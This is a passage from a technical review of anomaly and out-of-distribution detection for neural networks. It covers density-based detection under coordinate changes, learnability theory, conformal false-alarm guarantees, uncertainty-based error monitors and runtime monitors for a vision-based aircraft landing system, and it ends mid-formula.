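Whatever features a detector uses, someone has to choose a region that holds most of the normal data, and infinitely many regions hold the same share. For a standard bell curve, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability. So do the region below 1.645 and the whole line except the strip from −0.063 to 0.063. A detector that flags only that strip rejects the most ordinary readings and accepts a reading of 50, yet it has the same 5% false alarm rate as detectors based on the other two regions.

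The interval around the average is usually chosen because it is the shortest one that contains a given share of normal readings. In more dimensions, the density level set is the region with the smallest volume. But length and volume depend on how the readings are expressed. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that density-based detection can therefore fail even when the detector uses the true density.

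### The same data in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh start from the idea that an anomaly is an unusual object or event, and that a list of numbers is only one description of it. Encrypting a photograph of a dog changes all the numbers, but the object is still a photograph of a dog. They therefore propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, replacing the measurements x by f(x), where f is continuous and invertible, should not change which objects count as anomalies. Classification satisfies this principle because one can convert f(x) back to x and then apply a perfect classifier for x.

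Density thresholds don't meet it. If y = f(x), the density of y is

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant is the same kind of stretching factor as in a flow's likelihood, so the density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose a reading x has density 2x between 0 and 1. (Points scattered evenly over a disc of radius 1 have this distribution of distances from the centre.) The table shows what happens if the instrument reports x² or x⁴ instead.

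| Reported value | Density at x = 0.2 | Density at x = 0.9 | The 5% of readings with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.8 | x below 0.224 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | none, since all densities are equal |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 | x above 0.975 |

If one detector works with x and another with x⁴, each can use the exact density of its own variable and flag 5% of normal readings, yet the two may never flag the same reading.

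Squaring x made its density flat, and Le Lan and Dinh show that some transformation does the same to any density that is positive throughout a convex region. With one reading, the transformation replaces each value with the share of normal readings below it. With several, it does this to the first reading, then replaces the second with the share of second readings below it among normal cases with the same first reading, and so on. The transformed data are spread evenly over a cube. A density threshold then flags either every point or none, and a typicality test flags none, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

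Stretching a single coordinate can also give the points almost any densities, including higher densities for anomalies than for normal data. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a normalizing flow turns normal images into a perfect Gaussian, that doesn't determine which images land in its dense part.

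Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches the scale by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the order of the densities, but taking logarithms can change that order. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, measured the effect on simulated particle collisions. They described each collision by the masses of its two main jets (sprays of particles), and then by the logarithms of those masses, a common choice because the masses cover a wide range. For each description, they fitted a flow to ordinary collisions and selected the 1% with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

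The problem exists in one dimension, but it grows with the number of measurements. For pixel values between 0 and 1, squaring a value of 0.25 doubles its density, while squaring 0.5 leaves its density unchanged. If all 3,072 values are 0.25 in one image and 0.5 in another, squaring them raises the darker image's log-likelihood by 3,072 bits relative to the lighter one's. This is almost as large as the gap of about 3,300 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues found between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

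### Are some coordinates privileged?

One could reject the principle behind this argument. *Predictive Hypothesis Identification* (2008), a paper on statistical inference, says that an inference should not depend on the representation if one judges the representation irrelevant to the problem. An engineer may have good reasons to think it relevant. If a thermometer's error is the same size at every temperature, equal intervals in degrees contain equal numbers of distinguishable readings, so volume measured in degrees has a physical meaning that volume on a distorted scale lacks. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely distort their inputs to confuse a detector.

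But it is hard to claim this status for pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh point out that camera makers tune how film and sensors respond to colour, and software then adjusts and shrinks the images. They also give an example in which the density of pixel values is a misleading guide to anomalies. In an image of 15,625 pixels, about one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the shades of black fill 1,000 times as much of the colour space as white, so black and white have the same density. (This requires a white share of 1 in 1,001. The paper prints 1 in 1,001³, apparently by mistake.) The grey has a density ten times lower, so a density threshold flags only the grey pixels, which look almost black.

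In two or more dimensions, a detection rule that uses only the distribution of normal data can obey the principle only if it flags every point or none. To see why, take any two points and a transformation that swaps them without changing the distribution. Because the distribution is the same, the rule must flag the same set as before. But the principle also requires it to treat each point as it previously treated the other. The rule must therefore flag both points or neither, and this holds for every pair.

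With a single sensor, some useful rules obey the principle. One is to flag the lowest and highest 2.5% of readings, which works because a continuous, invertible change can only preserve or reverse their order. Points in a plane have no order that every such change preserves or reverses.

This result can count against the principle or against relying on normal data alone. Either way, a useful detector for several measurements has to treat some coordinates as privileged, and we can't tell which ones from the distribution of normal data.

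### A ratio that survives the change

A change of coordinates has no effect on the ratio between the density of anomalies, q(x), and the density of normal data, p(x). If anomalies make up a share π of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is an anomaly as

π / (1 − π) × q(x) / p(x).

Any transformation divides p and q by the same determinant, which cancels in the ratio q/p. In the example with density 2x, suppose anomalies are spread evenly over x, so q is 1. The ratio is then 2.5 at x = 0.2 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. If x is replaced by x⁴, q becomes 31.25 and 0.34 at these two points, but the ratios stay the same. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), a physics review, describes this cancellation as one of the main advantages of methods based on such ratios. Ranking inputs by q/p also gives the highest possible detection rate at every false alarm rate.

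But calculating the ratio requires knowing how anomalies are distributed. If q is 3x² instead of 1, the ratio becomes 0.3 at x = 0.2 and 1.35 at x = 0.9, so 0.9 is now the more suspicious reading, although the normal data haven't changed. A plain density threshold implicitly assumes that q is uniform, so choosing coordinates for it means guessing that anomalies are spread evenly in them. The correction for compressed file size instead assumes that anomalies are easy to compress. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a proof that no test can beat chance without any assumption about the distribution of anomalies.

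The argument does not apply to inputs that normal data could never include. Their density is zero in every coordinate system, so a perfect density model would always flag them. Le Lan and Dinh rule out this case by assuming that the density is positive everywhere, because even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible.

Using probabilities instead of densities removes the determinant but requires a choice of categories. Li and colleagues imagine normal data consisting of photographs of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a model of breeds makes every dog look anomalous, while a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats does not. The coarser categories are better for detecting other species, but the photographs don't determine whether that is the goal.

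### Better models, worse detectors

If detection depends on the ratio, a more accurate p does not necessarily give a better detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector models the normal data with a bell curve of the same width centred on μ and flags readings with low density under this model. With the correct value, μ = 0, the AUROC is 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model of normal data gets worse without limit, but the AUROC rises to 0.921, the best possible.

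A curve centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger readings, so it ranks readings by size, as does the true ratio, e^(2x−2). The bad model has the higher AUROC only because its error happens to make larger readings rank as more anomalous, and the anomalies here lie to the right of the normal data. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the bad model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct model would still have 0.855.

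Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models, including the Gaussian model of ImageNet features that detected anomalies better as its fit got worse. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on face photographs and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on new faces detected anomalies poorly, but beyond a certain point, further gains in likelihood made detection worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

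Testing for typicality instead of density also requires a choice, because a point can be typical by one statistic and atypical by another. If all the readings shift together, their average can be far from normal while the point they form stays at a typical distance from the centre of a Gaussian. The centre itself has a typical average, but its distance of zero is highly atypical. Whether to test the distance, the average or some other statistic depends on which anomalies one expects.

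### When can normal examples be enough?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat the question as one of learning theory. They define a domain as a distribution of normal data paired with a distribution of anomalies. An algorithm uses n normal examples to select a detector from a fixed family. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, as n grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest error the family allows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees this for all distributions at once.

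Over the set of all domains, detection is not learnable with any family of detectors in which at least two flag different inputs. The obstacle is overlap between normal data and anomalies. Where p and q are equal, the best detector accepts an input if anomalies make up less than half of all inputs and flags it if they make up more. Normal examples carry no information about that share. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share. In that case, the obstacle is that the best ranking depends on which part of the normal data the anomalies overlap.

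Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, includes, for each possible input, a detector that flags it, and sets no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet these conditions when inputs are continuous. The corresponding theorem for the AUROC applies when the family of rankings is sufficiently flexible and has a finite VC dimension d, and there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. With d = 10, that is about 1,500 inputs, while a 32 by 32 colour image with 256 levels per value has about 10^7,398 possible versions.

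When the number of possible inputs is finite, detection without overlap can be learnable, but only if the family contains almost every way of dividing the inputs into normal and anomalous. An algorithm can then safely accept only inputs it has already seen. If normal images were spread evenly over N possibilities, it would need about 3N examples to bring the false alarm rate down to 5%.

A more informative theorem covers a finite number of possible normal distributions over a bounded input space. In this setting, detection is learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution, one detector is nearly the best in the family both on the normal data and against every anomaly distribution that might occur with it. So normal examples are enough if the assumptions about anomalies already allow a single region to work against all of them.

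### How much do the impossibility results rule out?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results rely on too strict a definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues use uniform learnability, which requires one sample size to work for every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can keep drawing normal examples until it has enough, and the number it needs may depend on the distribution. The table shows when detection is learnable in each sense. Its rows about convex regions are for two or more dimensions.

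| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| Normal data and anomalies more than a known distance apart | yes | yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either the normal or the anomaly density is smooth to a known degree | yes | yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | no | no |
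| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal data have a density | yes | no |

The first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' result because it holds for non-uniform learning and for any family of detectors. It also disproves their conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough when some detector in the family makes no errors. In the counterexample, the right detector rejects a single number from 0 to 1 and accepts the rest, and normal examples never reveal which number it rejects. When a share α of the data is anomalous, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) on every domain. With 10% anomalies, that limit is 9%, while accepting everything gives an error of 10%.

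The positive results come with explicit algorithms. If anomalies are always more than a distance τ from normal data, a ball of radius τ around each training example contains no anomalies. The algorithm can therefore treat the union of these balls as normal, and this region grows as examples accumulate. If the normal region is convex, the algorithm uses the convex hull of the examples instead.

These algorithms can still need an impossible amount of data. If normal data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly in d dimensions and τ is 0.5, each small ball of radius τ covers at most 2^(−d) of its volume. Getting the false alarm rate down to 5% therefore takes at least 0.95 × 2^d examples, or about 10^30 in 100 dimensions. The convex hull needs even more data, about 10^100 points to fill a ball in 100 dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks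 have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between normal data and anomalies. This is plausible, but someone has to supply τ or the degree of smoothness, and users can't verify either from normal examples.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem where the true normal region belongs to a known family and every anomaly lies outside it. A natural method is to find every region in the family that contains all the examples, and accept only the points that lie in all of these regions. This works for all distributions exactly when the intersections of regions in the family have a finite VC dimension. The method works for boxes, because the intersection of boxes is a box. With 3,072 measurements per example, about 123,000 normal examples are enough for the tightest box around them to exclude at most 5% of normal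 data on average. The method doesn't work for half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, in two or more dimensions, because their intersections can form polygons with any number of sides.

If the answer has to be a member of the family, the conditions are stricter, and the best algorithm may have to choose at random. In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, the family contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} for i ≥ 3. After seeing many 1s and 2s, the cautious answer is {1, 2}, which isn't in the family. Picking i at random from a long list makes the detector unlikely to accept any particular anomaly. But these guarantees all require knowing the family. The pump's faulty reading was inside the box of normal readings, so a box would have missed it with any number of examples.

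### What normal data can guarantee

We can use normal data to control false alarms without assuming anything about anomalies. With any detector that gives higher scores to more anomalous inputs, we can score 999 normal examples it wasn't trained on, then flag a new input if its score is higher than the 950th smallest of those 999 scores.

If the new input is also normal and all 1,000 examples are exchangeable (every order of them is equally likely), the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it only at ranks 951 to 1,000, so the false alarm rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this rate. The calculation is the same whether there is one sensor or 3,072, and however well the score detects anomalies.

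A detector that flags 5% of cases at random meets the same guarantee of 5% false alarms, but it catches only 5% of anomalies. A threshold set in this way on the likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 would also keep false alarms at 5%, but it would miss nearly all images of house numbers. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) can let each anomaly come from a different, arbitrary distribution because this kind of guarantee depends only on the normal data.

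The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out examples. With a particular set of 999, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the held-out scores happen to be low, all the new inputs tested against that set look more anomalous than they should. The number of held-out examples also limits how rare false alarms can be. A p-value is the chance of a normal score at least as extreme as the one observed, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that n held-out examples can never give a p-value below 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of one false alarm in a million therefore takes 999,999 normal examples.

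Anomalies hidden among the held-out examples usually make the detector raise too few alarms, according to a bound in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose 100 of the 999 examples are anomalies, and all of them score higher than the normal ones. The threshold is then the 51st lowest anomaly score, so false alarms almost disappear, but the detector misses about half of all similar anomalies.

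### Adding examples of anomalies

Example anomalies provide the missing information about q, the density of anomalies. A classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs outputs a probability h(x) that x is an anomaly. With enough data, h/(1 − h) approaches q/p, where p is the density of normal inputs.

Nobody even has to label the anomalies. Kasieczka and colleagues train a classifier to separate a set of normal data from an unlabelled mixture that contains some anomalies. The density of the mixture divided by the normal density is

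1 − π + π q(x)/p(x),

which rises with q/p, so it ranks inputs in the same order. In a test with two-dimensional Gaussian data, where 10% of the mixture were anomalies, this method worked equally well in three coordinate systems. An autoencoder and a flow trained on normal data alone worked in the original coordinates, failed in the second system, and in the third ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data. The mixture has to contain enough anomalies for the classifier to find, however, and detectors trained on normal data don't have that requirement.

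For image classifiers, a common approach is outlier exposure, which adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training. The network minimises

error on normal images + α × error on outliers,

where the correct answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. The detector then flags images for which the highest class probability is low.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5. Detection improved on most of their six collections of anomalies, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The network also became less accurate on normal images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on CIFAR-10 classes under changed conditions, such as fog, blur or a different source of photographs. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images can also lower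 its confidence on familiar objects when conditions change.

Training on many outliers does not guarantee good detection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as training outliers. Standard outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.858 but an FPR95 of 69.2%. A new variant reduced the FPR95 to 63.6% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808. If the outliers come from a different dataset, the network may learn differences between the datasets instead of differences in content, as *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes.

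Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, where faults are too rare to collect a varied set of examples.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) argues against this because the model would need to be much more complex to capture that class's diversity. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on detector performance when the anomalies are known and labelled in advance, which it calls a strong assumption.

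Li and colleagues tested what happens when anomalies differ from the examples used in training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

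## Does leaving the normal region mean that the network will fail?

Someone who relies on a network usually wants to know whether its answer to a particular input is right. Whether the input resembles the training data matters only if it helps to predict that. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network f gets right its model scope,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining can change it even when the training data, and a region drawn around them in input space, stay the same.

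The network may be right about an input outside the normal region, in which case rejecting the input discards a correct answer. It may also be wrong about an input inside the region, and the monitor then does not flag the error.

Suppose a network uses one sensor to decide whether the pump is idling or running at full power. The readings follow a bell curve centred on −1 when the pump idles and on 1 at full power, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the pump spends half its time in each state. The best rule is to answer "idling" below 0 and "full power" above it, which is wrong 15.9% of the time. The smallest region that holds 95% of readings runs from about −2.65 to 2.65. The network is right 99.7% of the time outside this region, because very low readings nearly always come from idling and very high ones from full power. Flagging everything outside the region would therefore catch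 fewer than one error in a thousand. The network is least accurate at 0, where it can only guess and where the density of readings is highest.

The region is useful for catching readings that no longer reflect what the sensor is meant to measure. If the sensor breaks and reads 50, for example, the network outputs "full power" even though the reading has nothing to do with the state of the pump.

### Where do images stop being normal?

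Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a ResNet's accuracy at each one. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The decline is steady, and no step clearly marks where the images stop being normal.

One could place the boundary by comparing the harm of an error with the harm of rejecting a correct answer. At a factor of 2, the network gives about four correct answers for every error, so rejecting all these images reduces the total harm only if an error does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. For the same set of images, the boundary belongs between the originals and a factor of 2 if an error does ten times as much harm, but between factors of 3 and 4 if the two do equal harm.

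Another option is to call a set of images out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues accept that this definition is unambiguous, but it applies to a whole set and doesn't identify which images a monitor should reject. At a factor of 3, more than half of the answers are still right. The convex hull of the training data doesn't help either, because nearly all ordinary test images lie outside it. Asking people which images look abnormal doesn't settle the question, because the images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong.

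### What would a perfect detector miss?

To see how well unfamiliarity predicts errors, Guérin and colleagues built 27 test sets. Each combined ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the house-number collection with one of nine sets of OOD images. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the ordinary images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They used each test set with two network designs, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

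They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ordinary one. With new classes, it caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test images. It missed a larger share under changed conditions and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. That can't happen with new classes, because none of the labels the network can output is correct for them.

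The share of errors caught also depends on how common anomalies are. If a share π of all inputs belongs to new classes, and the network is wrong on a share e of normal inputs, a perfect detector catches

π / (π + (1 − π)e)

of all errors. With the ResNet's error rate of 6.3%, this is 94% when half the inputs are anomalies but only 14% when one in a hundred is. A system that rarely meets new classes makes most of its errors on familiar inputs, and even perfect OOD detection does nothing about those.

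Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, and four scores based on the network's outputs. The monitors' ranking for detecting OOD images differed from their ranking for detecting errors. Boxes, for example, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. The 54 scenarios share three image collections and two network designs, so they provide less evidence than 54 independent tests would. Still, they show that the best monitor for detecting OOD images is not always the best for detecting errors.

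The choice of standard also affects which examples should define the region. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Those images should count as normal for a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, but not for one that detects errors. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images before drawing the boxes, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of rejections that were justified barely changed. Henzinger and colleagues had already excluded such images from their original boxes.

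Judging monitors by how well they catch the network's errors is closer to what users need, but it requires labelled test images from the conditions in which the system will be used. A monitor can do well on every error in a benchmark and still miss errors caused by a condition nobody thought to include. OOD detection became popular partly because it seemed to protect against such unforeseen conditions.

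### Is the network's own uncertainty a better guide?

A classifier turns its score z_c for each class c into a probability with the softmax function,

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

The simplest uncertainty-based monitor rejects an input when the highest of these probabilities is low. In the pump example, a well-trained network gives "full power" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), so it is least certain near 0. Rejecting the 5% of readings closest to 0 catches about 15% of its errors, compared with less than 0.1% for the normal region. But when the broken sensor reads 50, the network gives "full power" a probability of almost 1, so the monitor accepts the reading. Uncertainty identifies inputs that are hard to assign to one of the known classes, and those inputs may be familiar.

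In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unseen subclasses of known classes, and entirely new classes. For each monitor, they rejected images one at a time, starting with the least trusted, and recorded the network's error rate on the rest. They scored each monitor by the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

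The table gives some of their results, in per cent, for a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet.

| Test | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, unseen subclasses | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| House numbers, with unseen digits | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 images | 5.3 | 4.9 |
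| CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet images | 20.8 | 18.5 |

No method beat the plain softmax probability across the whole range. Mahalanobis distance and other OOD methods did better mainly on new classes. For those tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out normal images that the classifier got wrong, which made these the tests most like OOD detection.

Rounding can also make the softmax probability look worse than it is. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this affects earlier comparisons too.

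Stronger networks have since reduced confident errors on new classes but not eliminated them. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the normal data and three collections of anomalies. The highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three other uncertainty measures also averaged over 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 was 83% for a small ResNet and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. Even the DINOv2 model would therefore accept more than half of the images from new classes, and it would misclassify every image it accepted from them.

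Some of these errors come with high confidence. Photographs of striped textures received about the same range of confidence scores as normal ImageNet images, so every uncertainty measure performed close to chance on them. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and tested it on images of dogs, which it classified as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

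Networks can also be highly uncertain about normal images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and found that networks were much less certain about them than about other normal images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

This counts against uncertainty as an OOD detector, but less so as an error detector. If a photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard, the network may well choose the object that isn't the official label, so low confidence is appropriate. But the confident answers about striped textures count against uncertainty as either kind of detector.

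The same issue arises in a language test by Li and colleagues, who used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on normal examples was 96.3%. For sentence pairs drawn from image captions (SNLI), the FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, depending on the uncertainty measure. Random scores would give 95%, so uncertainty did not help to identify these pairs. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia (QNLI), the FPR95 ranges from 83% to 88% in the detailed results, although the main text gives a figure above 92%. The caption pairs require the same three answers as the training data. If BART answers them correctly, a monitor for errors should accept them.

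Another approach is to keep several networks that all fit the training data and measure how much they disagree. If H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, the total uncertainty is

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement.

The average entropy should be high for ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph with two objects, while disagreement should be high for inputs that the training data do not cover. Li and colleagues object that enough normal data will eventually single out one network, so disagreement disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting anomalies with more training data.

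The objection works for a linear classifier because enough normal data determine all of its parameters. Larger networks can agree on all the normal data and still give different answers far from them, so their disagreement need not vanish. But in the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues, the disagreement measure did no better than the average entropy under distribution shift, where it should have had the advantage. This result offers little support for using the two measures for different purposes.

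Combining distance with uncertainty does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability, after putting them on the same scale. This helped some networks to detect textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If the features of a new class overlap with those of a known one, the class probabilities will overlap too, because the network calculates them from those features.

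### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

Turning a score into a monitor requires choosing a threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice depends on knowing the threat in advance. They combined three image collections, two networks and four monitoring methods into 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats like those in Guérin and colleagues' experiment. They judged each monitor by how well it detected the network's errors.

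For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways: with normal images only, with normal images and examples of that threat, with normal images and examples of the eight other threats, and with all of these together. The second way worked best. But engineers usually can't get examples of the threats a deployed monitor will face, and if they could, they would probably add them to the network's training data. Tests that tune the threshold on the same threat they evaluate are therefore likely to give overly optimistic results.

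A threshold set on normal images alone did at least as well as one set with the eight other threats included, provided it was chosen using a suitable measure. Dang and colleagues explain that unrelated threats spread the scores in both directions. The network classifies some altered images correctly despite their unusual scores, while some attacks cause errors but produce ordinary scores. A threshold that suits this mixture may therefore not suit any individual threat.

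They compared two measures for choosing the threshold. Let recall be the share of errors that the monitor rejects, precision the share of its rejections that are errors, and specificity the share of correct answers that it accepts. The measures are

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

g-mean = √(recall × specificity).

A useless monitor can have a high F1. If the network is wrong on 90% of the images used to set the threshold, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. In 116 of 864 experiments, choosing the threshold by F1 produced such a monitor. Its g-mean is 0, because its specificity is 0. Balancing the numbers of errors and correct answers before calculating F1 reduced the problem. The resulting monitors caught more errors than those tuned with g-mean, but they also rejected more correct answers.

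The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers did worse than g-mean tuning on both measures, even when the two methods used only normal images. Like the conformal guarantee, the 95% rule controls only how often the monitor rejects good inputs.

### Monitoring a landing aircraft

Aviation is a concrete example of these trade-offs because its safety targets are so strict. Large passenger aircraft must have no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Testing a network on images it wasn't trained on isn't enough to establish such a rate. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore also covers monitoring in operation, and Valentin and colleagues identify three things in it to monitor: the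 network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation.

For inputs, the guidance uses an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers designed a component to work in, including limits on weather, location and time of day. People specify this normal region in advance instead of estimating it from data.

Dario and colleagues built such a region for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It is a box with only six dimensions: distance to the runway, two angles for the flight path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The distance, for example, must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll at most 10 degrees either way. These quantities come from sensors such as GPS, so the monitor doesn't need a boundary around images. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set were inside the box, so they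 trained the network on images from that 64%.

A second monitor compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images, and flags the image if any of these is extreme. A third fits boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections and treats a detection whose features fall outside them as a possible error.

The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard that required close overlap between the runway's predicted and true positions. The first two columns of figures in the table give percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the percentage of rejected images on which the network was wrong.

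| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Training distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 39% of the correct answers. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be errors. The operating-domain and training-distribution monitors did barely better than that, so in this test, leaving either region was almost no help in predicting whether the network would fail. The chance of an error roughly doubled when the network's internal features were unusual.

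Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of images and catch errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting as many images at random would catch errors on 8.2%. Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors together catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But independent monitors that rejected images at random would come at least as close to their sum.

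The results were different when Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. With the weakest noise, the training-distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, including every one the network got wrong, but the network still got about 68% of them right. With one kind of blur at medium strength, the same monitor caught only 16% of the errors, probably because that blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures.

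The internal-features monitor did badly on noise. At the strongest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor flagged only 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the correct answers. This is probably because the monitor checks the features of each runway the network reports, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses the runway entirely. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

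Valentin and colleagues monitor the internal representation in a more interpretable way. Their vision transformer estimates where the runway's four corners are in an image. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each with 384 numbers. They describe each patch as a combination of at most eight directions from a list of 512. Some of these directions respond to runway edges or markings, others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite map.

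To separate the two kinds, they measured how evenly each direction appeared across images from four sources, then counted the more even half as content and the other half as style. About 82% of the network's reliance was on content directions. But the share was 80% for a second network, trained from scratch, whose average error was larger (7.4 pixels instead of 4.4), so relying on content does not guarantee accuracy.

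Their monitor looks at which directions are active in an image and calculates

P(accept) = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂),

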